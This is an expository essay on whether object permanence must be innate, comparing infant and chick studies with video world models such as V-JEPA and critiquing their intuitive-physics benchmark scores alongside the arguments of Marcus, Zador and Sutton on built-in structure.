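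Their view is close to what is now called architectural nativism, which holds that the learning machinery is innate while the content is learned. Munakata's network fits this description, since its feedback connections are a matter of architecture and the late start of its reaching output is a matter of timing. But the starting connections in McCoy and Griffiths's network are closer to innate representations, because its designers trained them to favour certain languages.

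In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained a network on sentences that contained other sentences, and it succeeded only when its memory was short at first and then grew. This suggested that a baby's limitations might help it to learn. But Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported in 1999 that similar networks learned well with a full memory from the start, so a designer should not assume that a machine needs to start with a limited memory.

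A small innate bias can also have large effects by changing what an infant experiences. Mark Johnson, who worked on both *Rethinking Innateness* and Munakata's study, had earlier proposed with John Morton that a system below the cortex makes newborns look at faces. In their account, the cortex then learns about faces over months from what the baby looks at. The newborn's system would be innate structure specific to faces, even though most knowledge about faces is learned.

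### The core-knowledge reply

Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and Knowledge*, counted Elman, Munakata and Thelen among researchers who favoured a "radically empiricist" view, which holds that encounters with objects wholly shape how infants represent them. She argued that studies of infants did not support this view, but acknowledged that they had not yet ruled out any position between it and its opposite.

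Some of the evidence since then favours her side. Newborns, who can't yet reach for things, perceive a partly hidden rod as whole under some conditions. The results from chicks are harder for constructivists to explain. Munakata's network learned to expect the ball only because the ball kept reappearing, whereas chicks found a hidden companion without having seen anything hidden before. Other chicks kept their expectations after seeing thousands of misleading events, but a network trained only on such events would presumably have learned the false rule.

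Constructivists could also count the spontaneous activity in a chick's eyes before hatching as experience, but then they would no longer be explaining object permanence by what the infant sees and does.

Defenders of core knowledge can also point out that the input to Munakata's network came already divided into a ball and a barrier, so the network never had to detect where one object ended and another began. Munakata and colleagues call this a simplification and don't assume that infants have such information innately. They expect that an adequate network would be "considerably more structured", and they accept that initial connections might favour object permanence from birth. The simulation therefore left part of the problem unsolved, though the designers' choices don't prove that infants start with the same structure.

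The table compares how the three theories explain early expectations about hidden objects. Xu's account draws on all three, since it combines specialised primitives, Bayesian learning and the child's own activity.

| Theory | Why young infants expect hidden objects to persist | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Core knowledge | An innate system keeps track of objects, including those out of sight | Newborn animals learn that hidden objects vanish as easily as that they persist |
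| Bayesian | Persistence is the most probable explanation of what infants have seen, given a prior that may itself be learned | Infants' expectations stay the same however much the evidence changes |
| Constructivist | Watching and acting on objects gradually strengthens a memory, which can guide looking before it can guide reaching | Human newborns expect hidden objects to persist before they have had any relevant experience |

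## Whether object permanence must be built into video models

Munakata's network learned to predict the return of a hidden ball, but its designers had already divided the scene into a ball and a barrier. Real video is only a grid of pixels whose colours change from frame to frame. A machine that learned object permanence from video alone, with no built-in notion of an object, would show that experience can supply much more of the concept. In 2025 researchers at Meta reported such a machine, but later tests have made their result harder to interpret.

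### Surprise as prediction error

The machines in this debate are world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change, in some cases in response to actions. Since a world model makes predictions, researchers can run a violation-of-expectation test on it without having to interpret looking times:

1. They make two videos that differ in one event. In both, a ball rolls behind a screen. When the screen drops, the ball is there in one video and missing in the other.
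2. The model receives the opening frames and predicts what comes next.
3. A program measures how far the prediction is from what the video goes on to show. Researchers call this distance the model's surprise.
4. The model passes if its surprise is greater for the impossible video. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Surprise is d(p(c), t), where c is the model's encoding of the frames so far, p(c) is its prediction, t is its encoding of the frames that follow, and d is a measure of distance.

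A model doesn't get tired or bored, but a large prediction error, like an infant's long look, can have many causes. A video may be hard to predict because it contains a lot of movement or an odd colour. A single error figure therefore doesn't separate novelty from impossibility, which seem to affect infants differently.

### Models that start with objects

Some earlier models had objects built in. ADEPT, which Kevin Smith, Spelke, Ullman, Tenenbaum and others presented in 2019, represents a scene as a set of roughly described objects, much like the game-engine model of core knowledge. It keeps estimating an object's position while the object is out of sight. As Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, ADEPT was built to do this, so its success could not show whether a machine can learn to do it.

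Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, left more to learning. Their model, PLATO, learned from videos how objects behave, but the videos came with extra data that, according to ScienceAlert, helped it recognise the objects and their movement in three dimensions. Models without a separate representation of each object did worse than PLATO. The psychologist Susan Hespos, who wrote an editorial about the study, told Scientific American that learning from experience "goes far. But only so far."

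PLATO's results are good evidence that dividing a scene into objects helps a model learn physics. They can't show that a designer has to build in the division, since a different kind of model might learn to make it.

### V-JEPA learns without objects

Meta's V-JEPA has no built-in objects. It consists mainly of two neural networks, an encoder that turns patches of video into features (lists of numbers that summarise their content) and a predictor that fills in missing features. Training repeats three steps:

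1. A program masks a large block of the picture for the whole length of a clip.
2. The encoder processes what is left, and the predictor estimates the features of the masked part.
3. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the full clip, and the difference between its features and the estimate is the error that training reduces.

Predicting features lets the encoder leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves. A model that predicts pixels is trained to predict those details too.

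*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether V-JEPA could pick out the impossible video in each pair from three sets of paired videos, without being trained for the task. V-JEPA was right on 98 per cent of pairs in IntPhys, 66 per cent in GRASP and 62 per cent in InfLevel. A model that predicts pixels and two large language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks.

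They then compared five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA with 20 untrained networks on each physical property. Untrained networks are a fairer baseline than 50 per cent, because simple visual differences are enough to answer correctly on some test videos. On one GRASP property, whether objects need support, untrained networks averaged 58 per cent.

| Test set | Object permanence: trained and untrained (per cent) | Other properties with a clear gain | No significant gain |
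|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 86 and 51 | Continuity, constant shape | None |
| GRASP | 71 and 54 | Continuity, support, gravity, inertia | Constant colour, solidity, collision |
| InfLevel | 72 and 53 | None | Gravity, solidity |

V-JEPA therefore did best on properties of single objects and worst where one object acts on another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself, the explanation constructivists would expect.

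The kind of video also mattered. Copies trained on tutorials, such as cooking videos, did well on IntPhys, while copies trained on short clips of simple hand movements scored close to chance. One copy trained on only 128 hours of tutorials still scored above 70 per cent on every IntPhys property, but it went through those hours about 2,000 times, because all the copies in that comparison processed the equivalent of 30 years of video.

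Garrido and colleagues concluded that a general learning principle can produce intuitive physics without "hardwired core knowledge". But their scores are best cases, because for each model and property they chose the number of opening frames that gave the highest accuracy. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports a rerun of GRASP with one fixed setting, in which the original V-JEPA scored 50.7 per cent overall and 56.5 on object permanence. A version trained further on video and physical measurements scored 57.8 per cent overall and 70.1 on object permanence. The settings evidently account for much of the 2025 result on GRASP.

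### A harder test and newer scores

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses more realistic videos, with shadows, natural obstacles and, in some scenes, a moving camera. It tests permanence, solidity, continuity and whether objects keep their properties. An ending that is possible in one pair of videos is impossible in a related pair, so a model can't pass by always rating an empty stage as more surprising. People were right 96.4 per cent of the time.

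Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used this test to examine whether models fail because they are trained on the wrong kind of video. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months, and compared it with three existing models.

| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2 score (per cent) |
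|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly filmed by adults | 52 |
| VideoMAE | Head-camera video | 53 |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54 |

The last row shows the model that scored above 70 per cent on every property of the older test. Its drop to near chance suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to the simpler scenes.

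The test was too hard to show whether a child's view helps, since V-JEPA 2 did no better than the head-camera model despite having more than 3,600 times as much video. Su and colleagues also point out that SAYCam covers only a small part of what a child sees and leaves out the child's own movements. Its recordings start at six months, but younger infants in the rotating-screen experiment already expected a hidden box to persist.

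Later scores are higher. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell possible from impossible videos using models' internal features. Accuracy ranged from roughly 55 to 68 per cent across the models, and models that generate video did about as well as encoders. The features therefore contain some relevant information, but these results don't show that the models use it when they predict.

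*GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score, 93.3 per cent, which is nearly as high as people's. It uses four encoders trained only on still images. Each encoder turns a video's frames into a series of points, and a jerky path between the points suggests an impossible event. Single encoders scored between 58.8 and 61.7 per cent. Taking a majority vote gave 77.5 per cent, and letting the most confident encoder decide gave 93.3 per cent.

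That last jump is suspiciously large. If four encoders were each right on 60 per cent of pairs and erred independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97 per cent, of pairs. The 93 per cent score looks more like the share of pairs that at least one encoder got right than the accuracy of a rule that must choose between encoders without knowing the answer.

The method doesn't provide evidence of object permanence. Its signal falls almost to zero while objects are hidden, whereas a brain signal that reflects how many objects an adult is keeping in mind persists. Internò and colleagues don't claim that the encoders represent physics. But if a method with no memory of hidden objects can do this well, a high score on IntPhys 2 can't establish that a model remembers them.

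### Looking for the hidden ball inside V-JEPA 2

In October 2026 Xie and Alanwar took a more direct approach. They examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts for the exact place where a hidden object should be:

1. They drew a ball moving at a steady speed across a textured background, and made two versions of what followed. In one the ball kept going and in the other it vanished. The two versions differed only within the strip along the ball's path.
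2. From that moment on, they withheld the strip from the model but left the rest of the picture visible.
3. The predictor filled in the features of the missing strip.
4. The encoder processed both complete versions, which gave the researchers its features for a strip with the ball and a strip without it.
5. Every 0.27 seconds, they checked which of the two the prediction was closer to.

The table shows the share of 60 scenes in which the prediction was closer to the version with the ball. In the control, no ball ever appeared, so any score above zero shows a bias towards predicting one.

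| Version of V-JEPA 2 | Moving ball, just hidden | Moving ball, 0.27 seconds later | Stationary ball, average from 0.53 seconds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Large | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Medium, no ball ever shown | 0.30 | 0.00 | At most 0.07 |

A program that copied the last visible picture would have kept the stationary ball in 97 or 98 per cent of scenes, but the predictor usually filled the gap with background. Its output still contained a trace of the ball, because even three seconds later it was slightly closer to the version with the ball than it was in scenes that had never contained one. The trace was too weak to make the output closer to that version than to the one without the ball, much as Munakata thinks an infant's memory of a hidden toy can be too weak to guide a reach.

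The encoder's features contained the missing information. A simple classifier applied to them was always correct about whether a visible ball was present. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, the classifier was still 91 to 100 per cent accurate over the next 3.5 seconds at detecting from the closed box's features whether the ball was inside. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames from before the box closed, so it isn't remembering the ball as a person would. But the predictor receives the same features, and when Xie and Alanwar applied the classifier to the predictor's output, the classifier found the ball in 2 per cent of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

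V-JEPA 2's training may explain why its predictor makes so little use of the past. In training, the area around a masked block often stays visible, so the predictor can fill the gap from its surroundings at the same moment. When the researchers showed the ball again at the end of the clip, this changed only the prediction for the moment just before the ball reappeared. When they also hid 90 per cent of the surroundings, as training does, the medium version kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two versions still lost it almost at once.

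### Three thousand steps of practice

Xie and Alanwar then trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on simple animations in which a ball enters a box that later opens. Before this training, its prediction for the opened box matched the version with the ball in at most 17 per cent of scenes. Afterwards it matched that version in every scene, for delays of up to 2.9 seconds, whether or not the box had moved. It almost never predicted a ball when none had entered the box.

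The perfect score is unsurprising because the training scenes closely resemble the test scenes. With backgrounds from natural video, the score was 85 to 97 per cent. The model's learned behaviour was also rather rigid. In the test with the moving ball, the retrained predictor saw at the end of the clip that the strip was empty, but it still filled in a ball in at least 65 per cent of scenes for another 1.6 seconds after the ball was hidden. In the terms of the Bayesian accounts, training had given it a strong prior that the evidence did not correct.

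This training also raised the medium model's score on the older IntPhys test from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. Other training raised the score just as much, so the gain may not be due to the new expectation about boxes.

| Extra training for the predictor | IntPhys score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2 |
| Balls enter boxes that later open | 93.3 |
| Similar scenes without the box exercise | 94.3 |
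| Scenes in which nothing moves | 93.8 |
| Scenes in which every object jumps to a random place in each frame | 88.7 |

Training on the scenes in the last row raised the score by 4.5 points, even though those scenes contain no evidence that objects persist and, if anything, suggest the opposite. The score can therefore improve because a model gets used to computer-drawn scenes or to smooth motion. A different scoring rule also changed which kind of training seemed to help most.

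A model's IntPhys score can also fall when the model gets better at permanence. The researchers trained both the encoder and the predictor partly on videos of real hands closing over a coin. When the hand reopened, the model's predictions mostly distinguished a coin that was still there from one that someone had taken away beforehand. But its IntPhys score dropped to about 30 per cent, well below chance.

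### Prediction error follows the movement

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found a simple case in which surprise has little to do with physics. They made videos of a falling sphere that either stopped at the height of a platform or fell past it. The platform was solid in half of the videos and had an opening under the sphere in the other half. The sphere should stop on a solid platform and fall through an opening, so each outcome is normal with one platform and impossible with the other.

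| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

On average, V-JEPA 2 made larger errors when the sphere stopped, whether or not anything blocked it. A researcher who used only the videos with the opening would have concluded that the model understands support. The videos without the opening serve the same purpose as the control in the rotating-screen experiment, where the box stood to one side and blocked nothing.

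Hristov and colleagues also set a single error threshold for classifying videos as impossible, but the threshold misclassified about 69 per cent of the possible videos. In a different set of videos, repeating one frame produced larger errors than the original clip, although nothing moved. All the sphere videos were variations on one scene, so the model may do better on other scenes. Even so, a high error is weak evidence that a model has an expectation unless researchers have also varied the movement and the appearance.

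### Training permanence from 1.5 million clips

A designer who mainly wants a model to respect object permanence can teach it through the training data. For *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (September 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues wrote 150 small programs that each animate one kind of situation, such as balls rolling through a tunnel or a cup with a ball under it on a turntable. Some follow Baillargeon's experiments. Each program produced 10,000 five-second clips that vary in colour, lighting and other details. Together they make about 2,100 hours of video about objects that are hidden or solid.

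Each clip in the collection, called WROP, stops just before the key event, and a model has to generate the rest. The researchers trained an existing model with 16 billion parameters on the clips. Twenty people then compared its videos with those of 13 other models, without knowing which model had made each video.

The trained model came third overall. It ranked first among the four models that continue a video from its last frame, and its lead over the second of these implies that people would prefer its videos about 78 per cent of the time. It was best at making objects reappear after a screen had passed in front of them, but only eighth at collisions. V-JEPA had shown a similar weakness.

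Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the lead to training alone, because the models also differ in design. The 14 models did not include the original model from before this training, so the ranking has no before-and-after comparison. The test clips also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the results don't show whether the model, like the chicks, would handle a kind of hiding it had never practised.

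These results give engineers a third option besides programming objects into a model or hoping that it discovers them. They can keep the architecture general and use made-up examples to teach the model to expect objects to persist, an approach McCoy and Griffiths used for language.

### If a model learned it, must infants have learned it too?

When Quanta Magazine (2025) reported on V-JEPA, it described children's grasp of object permanence as "learned through observation" and added that some AI models now had it too. That is a tempting comparison, and it rests on an argument with three steps:

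1. V-JEPA has no built-in structure specific to objects.
2. It acquired object permanence by watching videos.
3. Therefore object permanence does not have to be innate.

The first step is largely right. V-JEPA has plenty of inductive bias, including how it divides a picture into patches and how training masks the video. But these biases are not specific to objects, so V-JEPA is an empiricist system by Long's definition.

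The second step is the weak one. The released V-JEPA 2 loses track of most hidden objects within a fraction of a second, so its good scores on the older IntPhys test don't establish that it has object permanence. Xie and Alanwar provide better evidence. They trained the small version further on ordinary video, with the usual kind of masking and nothing specific to boxes, and it then kept track of a moving hidden object for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. It still lost track of stationary objects in most scenes. So a general learner can pick up a patchy, short-lived form of object permanence from video.

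Even that counts against the strongest nativist position, that no learner could acquire any such expectation without built-in knowledge of objects. It also weakens poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments, because video must contain some of the necessary information. The failures of current models don't show that the strong position is right, since a model with another architecture, more suitable video or the chance to act might succeed where V-JEPA failed.

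Showing that a machine can learn something doesn't show that infants learn it. Spelke's theory is about how infants start out, and it could be true even if a baby without core knowledge would eventually learn the same things. V-JEPA also can't explain the results from chicks that had never seen anything hidden, because its training videos are full of objects that pass behind others and reappear.

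The model and the infants don't have the same ability, either. Five-month-olds apparently kept track of a stationary box behind a screen for up to ten seconds, while V-JEPA 2 usually loses track of a stationary ball in less than a second. A model would be more relevant to infants if it learned from what babies see in their first few months and then showed the same pattern of results. For example, it should predict that a hidden box will stop a screen, but its prediction error should not rise when a duck and a shoe turn out to be one object. Such a model would make it plausible that infants learn object permanence. Evidence that they do would have to come from infants, ideally newborns who have not yet had time to see things disappear and return.

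## How much structure a machine needs when experience is scarce

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than 1.7 million hours of video. A child who is awake for ten hours a day would need over 450 years to see that much, yet infants only a few months old seem to expect hidden objects to persist. Infants may need less data partly because they can touch things and move around. But a learner that gets more out of the same data must already lean towards the right hypotheses. Researchers disagree about whether this bias has to concern particular subjects, such as objects, and whether engineers should build it in by hand.

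### Marcus on what to build in

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting connections after a reward. His argument for building in more runs roughly as follows:

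1. No learner can manage on experience alone, because it needs some way to generalise.
2. Whatever a designer leaves out, experience has to supply, and for hard problems it may not be able to.
3. The most impressive learning machines have had a lot built in to suit their tasks.
4. Machines that are meant to learn as widely as people do will therefore need more built-in structure, and infants are a good place to look for it.

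The bath toys establish the first premise. For the third, Marcus relies on DeepMind's Go program, which the company presented as a blank slate. Besides the rules and the board, DeepMind built in tree search, which explores possible moves and replies and tallies how they turn out. It also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, but left this out of the chess version, where it would be false. DeepMind's earlier Atari player had neither tree search nor built-in rules. Marcus suspects that it would have failed at Go, but he has no experiment to show it.

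DeepMind later tested part of Marcus's argument. He had expected that a single system for both Atari and board games would need more innate machinery than either of the earlier systems. DeepMind's MuZero, cited in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), played both with less built-in knowledge of the games. It learned its own model of each game instead of using programmed rules, but DeepMind still supplied the tree search it used to plan.

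In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, Marcus proposed ten things that a machine might need from the start. They included representations of objects, places and paths, an understanding of causes, and the difference between a kind of thing and a particular example of it. Several came from Spelke's work. LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun is best known for convolution, which applies the same connections everywhere in a picture, and that LeCun justified it in 1989 by the need to build in some knowledge of the task.

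Marcus admits that his positive case for built-in structure is weaker than his criticism of DeepMind, because nobody had searched systematically for the built-in knowledge that helps across many tasks. Still, he argues well that less structure isn't always better. A baby ibex on a cliff could perhaps learn where to put its feet, but a mistake while learning could kill it.

### The genomic bottleneck

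Animals like the ibex are the starting point for Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*. He is a neuroscientist, and his argument has five steps:

1. Many animals behave competently very early. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt.
2. That is too little time to learn such things, even with a much better learning algorithm than any we know.
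3. Evolution must therefore have put much of what these animals need into their genomes, as instructions for wiring a brain.
4. A genome is far too small to list every connection in a large brain.
5. It must instead contain compact rules from which the wiring grows.

The third step has some direct support. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

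The fourth step is a matter of arithmetic:

- The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or three-quarters of a gigabyte.
- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections.
- Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.
- A full list would therefore need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

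The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Its wiring list would take up about seven kilobytes by the same calculation, and individual worms do have largely the same wiring.

Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful. A rule that has to serve many parts of the brain can't contain much detail about any of them, so it is more likely to work in new situations. The areas of cortex that handle sight and sound, for example, have quite similar wiring. In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tried the idea by compressing trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude. Networks rebuilt from the compressed version performed well before any further training, in some cases almost as well as the originals.

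The size of the genome supports nativism less than Zador's conclusion suggests. Elman and colleagues used the same shortage of genes to argue that innate representations must be rare in the cortex. Both inferences go too far. The genome's size limits how it can specify a brain, but we can infer little from it about which subjects its rules can cover. A compact rule might produce a general learning device or a specific skill, such as a spider's hunting. Three-quarters of a gigabyte is also not small for a set of rules, even if the rest of the body needs most of it, because a program that keeps track of a few solid objects would fit in that space thousands of times.

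Human babies are also a poor example of the first step, since they can't walk, hunt or even hold up their heads. Zador acknowledges that people spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. He thinks innate and learned structure work together, as when a rat pup first leaves the nest. Cells that mark its location start to form a map at once, but the map's contents depend on where the pup goes.

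### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument against building things in comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and argues that:

1. Computing gets exponentially cheaper.
2. Knowledge that researchers build in helps at first, but it tends to complicate a method and make it less able to use more computing.
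3. General methods that can use more computing therefore win in the end, and by a large margin.
4. Researchers should build in only methods for discovering knowledge, and leave the knowledge itself out.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton argues against building space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries into learning machines, because he thinks the world is too complicated for simple ideas about them. The first three are close to systems on Spelke's list of core knowledge.

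In 2020 Marcus replied that Sutton's examples came from closed problems, such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. He showed that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, couldn't keep track of clothes left at the dry cleaner's and placed them "at my mom's house" instead.

That reply is much less convincing now that language models are good at conversation, translation and reasoning, with little built in about any of them. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) points out that much the same procedure, making small adjustments to reduce errors, now trains systems that write, draw and play games. He calls the old objection that networks trained this way could never manage structured thought "no longer plausible". But he doesn't conclude that people learn everything with one general-purpose system, and the success of a common learning rule doesn't imply that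 they do.

Sutton's argument is much weaker when experience is scarce. His first premise is that computing gets cheaper every year, but cheaper computing doesn't give a baby more hours of experience in a day. A robot that has to fall over to learn about balance has the same problem. Extra computing lets a learner go over the same data again, but the results can be disappointing. The V-JEPA model that went through its 128 hours of tutorials about 2,000 times still scored close to chance on the harder physics test.

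### Evolution as a search for priors

Sutton's conclusion is compatible with machines that start with rich structure, as long as people don't design that structure. People didn't design the infant's prior either. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of learning that runs over generations, and an animal's own learning as an inner loop. The outer loop has run for hundreds of millions of years, over the lives of many quadrillions of individuals. On this view, training a large network from random connections has to cover both loops, so it isn't surprising that the network needs more data than a child.

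Marcus calls the claim that evolution is a form of learning one of the weakest replies he has heard. If evolution counts as learning, he says, the formation of rocks might too, and the word would no longer distinguish nativists from anyone else. In his view, evolution is a way to build prior knowledge into a creature, not an alternative to having it. He is right that the creature is born with the structure, however it got there. But engineers also have to decide how to find that structure, and a process like evolution is an alternative to writing it by hand.

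Dupoux and colleagues, who include LeCun, set out how the search might work:

1. A set of numbers, φ, plays the part of the genes. It fixes the starting state of a learner with three parts: A learns by watching, B learns by acting, and M decides what to attend to and when to switch between them.
2. The learner lives in a simulated environment. A and B change with experience, while M stays as it was at birth.
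3. At the end of its life, a fitness function L measures how well it did.
4. An outer loop adjusts φ so that the next learners do better.

In symbols, the outer loop looks for the φ that minimises

L(A₀ … A_K, B₀ … B_K)

where φ determines A₀, B₀ and M, and each later state depends on M, the state before it and the environment.

People would design only the fitness function and the environments, but this would still give them a lot of influence. If objects in every simulated world are solid and lasting, the outer loop can produce a prior that favours such objects, but nothing would select for a prior about agents unless some worlds contained other agents. McCoy and Griffiths's language network was a small version of this scheme, and they too had to choose its training data.

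The scheme also takes a huge amount of computation, because a whole simulated life gives the outer loop only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of lives, each with millions of data points. They suggest starting with simple worlds and gradually making them less predictable.

Most of the innate structure in their proposal concerns how to learn, such as when to explore and which signals to attend to, so the proposal doesn't mean that LeCun has accepted Marcus's list. But some of the structure is specific to a subject. They note that a newborn's preference for faces may need only a detector for a dark T shape on a light background, which would evolve easily.

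### Predicting the next frame from a tenth of it

Nobody has yet run such a search on anything like the scale of a child's life. But researchers can give a machine a child's data and see how much structure they have to add by hand. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, using 868 hours of video from cameras on the heads of 34 children. Most of the children were between five months and three years old, and about 100 hours came from a preschool. "Zero-shot" means the model performs a task without having seen any examples of it with the correct answers.

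The model learns from pairs of frames:

1. A program picks two frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart and divides each into 1,024 small patches.
2. A neural network receives the whole first frame, but only a random 10 per cent of the patches from the second.
3. It predicts the rest of the second frame.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and actual colours.

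The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network needs the few patches from the second frame mainly to determine what has moved, including the camera. In a test on 100 clips, revealing 1 per cent of the second frame's patches cut the error on the rest by 65 per cent, and revealing 10 per cent cut it by 90 per cent.

A network that completes pictures doesn't directly output where the objects are, so Aw and colleagues extract that information by changing the input slightly and comparing the predictions with and without the change. To follow a point from one frame to the next, they add a tiny white dot there in the first frame and run the network with and without the dot. The place where the two predictions differ most is the network's estimate of where the point has moved.

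To find an object, the researchers make the network predict a movement that never happened. For example, they copy a patch of a cup and put it 25 to 35 pixels away in the second frame, which is otherwise hidden. They also reveal the corners of the picture unchanged to indicate that the camera hasn't moved, which a baby could tell from its sense of balance. The network then fills in the rest of the scene. If it has learned how cups behave, it predicts that the whole cup moves with the patch and the table stays where it was. The researchers use the dot method to measure which parts moved, repeat this for eight directions and combine the results into an outline of the object.

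The other procedures build on these in the same way. To estimate depth, the researchers give the network two simultaneous pictures from a pair of cameras and use dots to measure how far each point shifts between them, since nearer points shift further. For physics, they show the network where a hand has moved to, and it predicts what happens to the things the hand touches.

Kellman and Spelke's four-month-olds used a similar cue, but they needed to see real movement. This model can simulate it. Showing the model the partly hidden rod would be an easy way to test how closely it resembles the infants.

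### Results by task

The table gives scores for the larger of two versions of the model, which has a billion adjustable connections. All scores are percentages. The score for outlining objects is the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. The specialised systems learned from examples with the correct answers. For following a point, the table gives the best specialised system that, like the new model, saw only two frames.

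| Task | New model, children's video | New model, 7,000 hours of varied video | V-JEPA 2, children's video | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a point | 65.0 | 74.0 | 21.5 | 62.5 |
| Judging which of two points is farther away | 89.3 | 96.1 | 68.0 | 100 |
| Outlining objects | 50.0 | 61.0 | 37.3 | 62.2 |
| Predicting the effect of a moving hand | 95 | 100 | 37 | None tested |

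These scores are remarkable for a model that learned only from children's cameras. Children's video is blurry, repetitive and badly framed, and other methods that do well with tidy internet pictures usually do much worse when trained on it. V-JEPA 2, for example, scored 96 per cent on the hand test after its usual training but 37 per cent after training on the children's video.

Aw and colleagues then trained the model on 132 hours of recordings, about two weeks of waking life, from one child between the ages of 9 and 30 months. The results were much the same on most tasks. They also held up when the model went through the recordings just once, in order of age, with clips shuffled only within each day or even within five minutes. Neural networks often forget old material when they learn in sequence, so this result brings the model closer to how a child has to learn.

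Some of the comparisons are less impressive than they look. The depth score comes from about 100 pairs of points, and the model had two views of each scene, while most of the systems it beat had one. The model's advantage in finding objects also depends on which system it is compared with. DINOv3, a general model of still images, scored 48.4 per cent after training on the same children's video, and 51.9 per cent with larger pictures. The researchers gave DINOv3 the most favourable settings, but it found objects simply by grouping patches with similar features.

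The hand test consists of 100 pairs of tabletop pictures in which, for example, a hand pushes one object into another or removes an object's support. The test is easy to pass. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to what happened than to the starting picture, so the object need only move in roughly the right way. A stricter measure, the model's error in how far things moved, averaged 7 pixels when the hand moved a single object but over 20 when one object rested on another.

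The researchers also compared the models' features with brain activity in people and monkeys looking at pictures. Training on children's video instead of the usual data reduced V-JEPA 2's match with higher visual areas by 10.4 per cent, but the new model's by only about 2 per cent. This supports the view that the new method works better with a child's data. The new model still isn't much more like a brain than V-JEPA 2, because V-JEPA 2 started with a better match and the two ended up nearly level.

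### Which parts of the design matter

Two design choices could explain these results: what the network has to predict and how researchers query it afterwards. Aw and colleagues varied both, using the smaller version of the model and the children's video. They compared their own query method, which changes the input, with feature matching, a standard method that looks for patches with similar features.

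| What the network sees in training | Following a point: matching | Following a point: changing the input | Outlining objects: matching | Outlining objects: changing the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the first frame, 10% of the second | 52.6 | 61.6 | 41.7 | 49.6 |
| 10% of each frame | 34.4 | 54.2 | 37.9 | 47.9 |
| 55% of each frame | 12.7 | 48.2 | 16.3 | 21.3 |

The first and last rows show the effect of structure most clearly. In both, the network has the same architecture and is given the equivalent of 1.1 frames from the same videos. Only the distribution of the missing patches differs, but the score for outlining objects falls from 49.6 to 21.3 per cent. The score on depth, where guessing gives 50 per cent, falls from 94 to 74. A network given half of each frame can fill many gaps from the patches around them, while one given almost nothing of the second frame has to infer where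 everything went.

This rule is an inductive bias, but hardly an innate idea of an object. It selects the problems the machine trains on. An engineer could apply it to any video, and Aw and colleagues think it could extend to data other than pictures. This may be their most useful result for anyone who wants machines to learn from little experience, because changing the learning objective achieved more than a designer might have expected from built-in facts about objects.

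The method of questioning matters less, though it helps in every row. With the standard training, it adds eight or nine points on these two tasks.

### What two frames leave out

The model can't have object permanence in any useful sense, because it processes only two frames less than half a second apart. Aw and colleagues deliberately left permanence out of their physics test, arguing that a model might fail such a test merely because its memory is short. This is reasonable for studying collisions, but their results don't bear on object permanence, the ability at the centre of the dispute over infants.

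The model also has no concepts that correspond to words. It can outline two cups without treating them as the same kind of thing. And because it makes a single prediction, it averages the possibilities when the outcome is uncertain and produces a blur. The one-year-olds who watched bouncing objects seemed to expect some outcomes more strongly than others.

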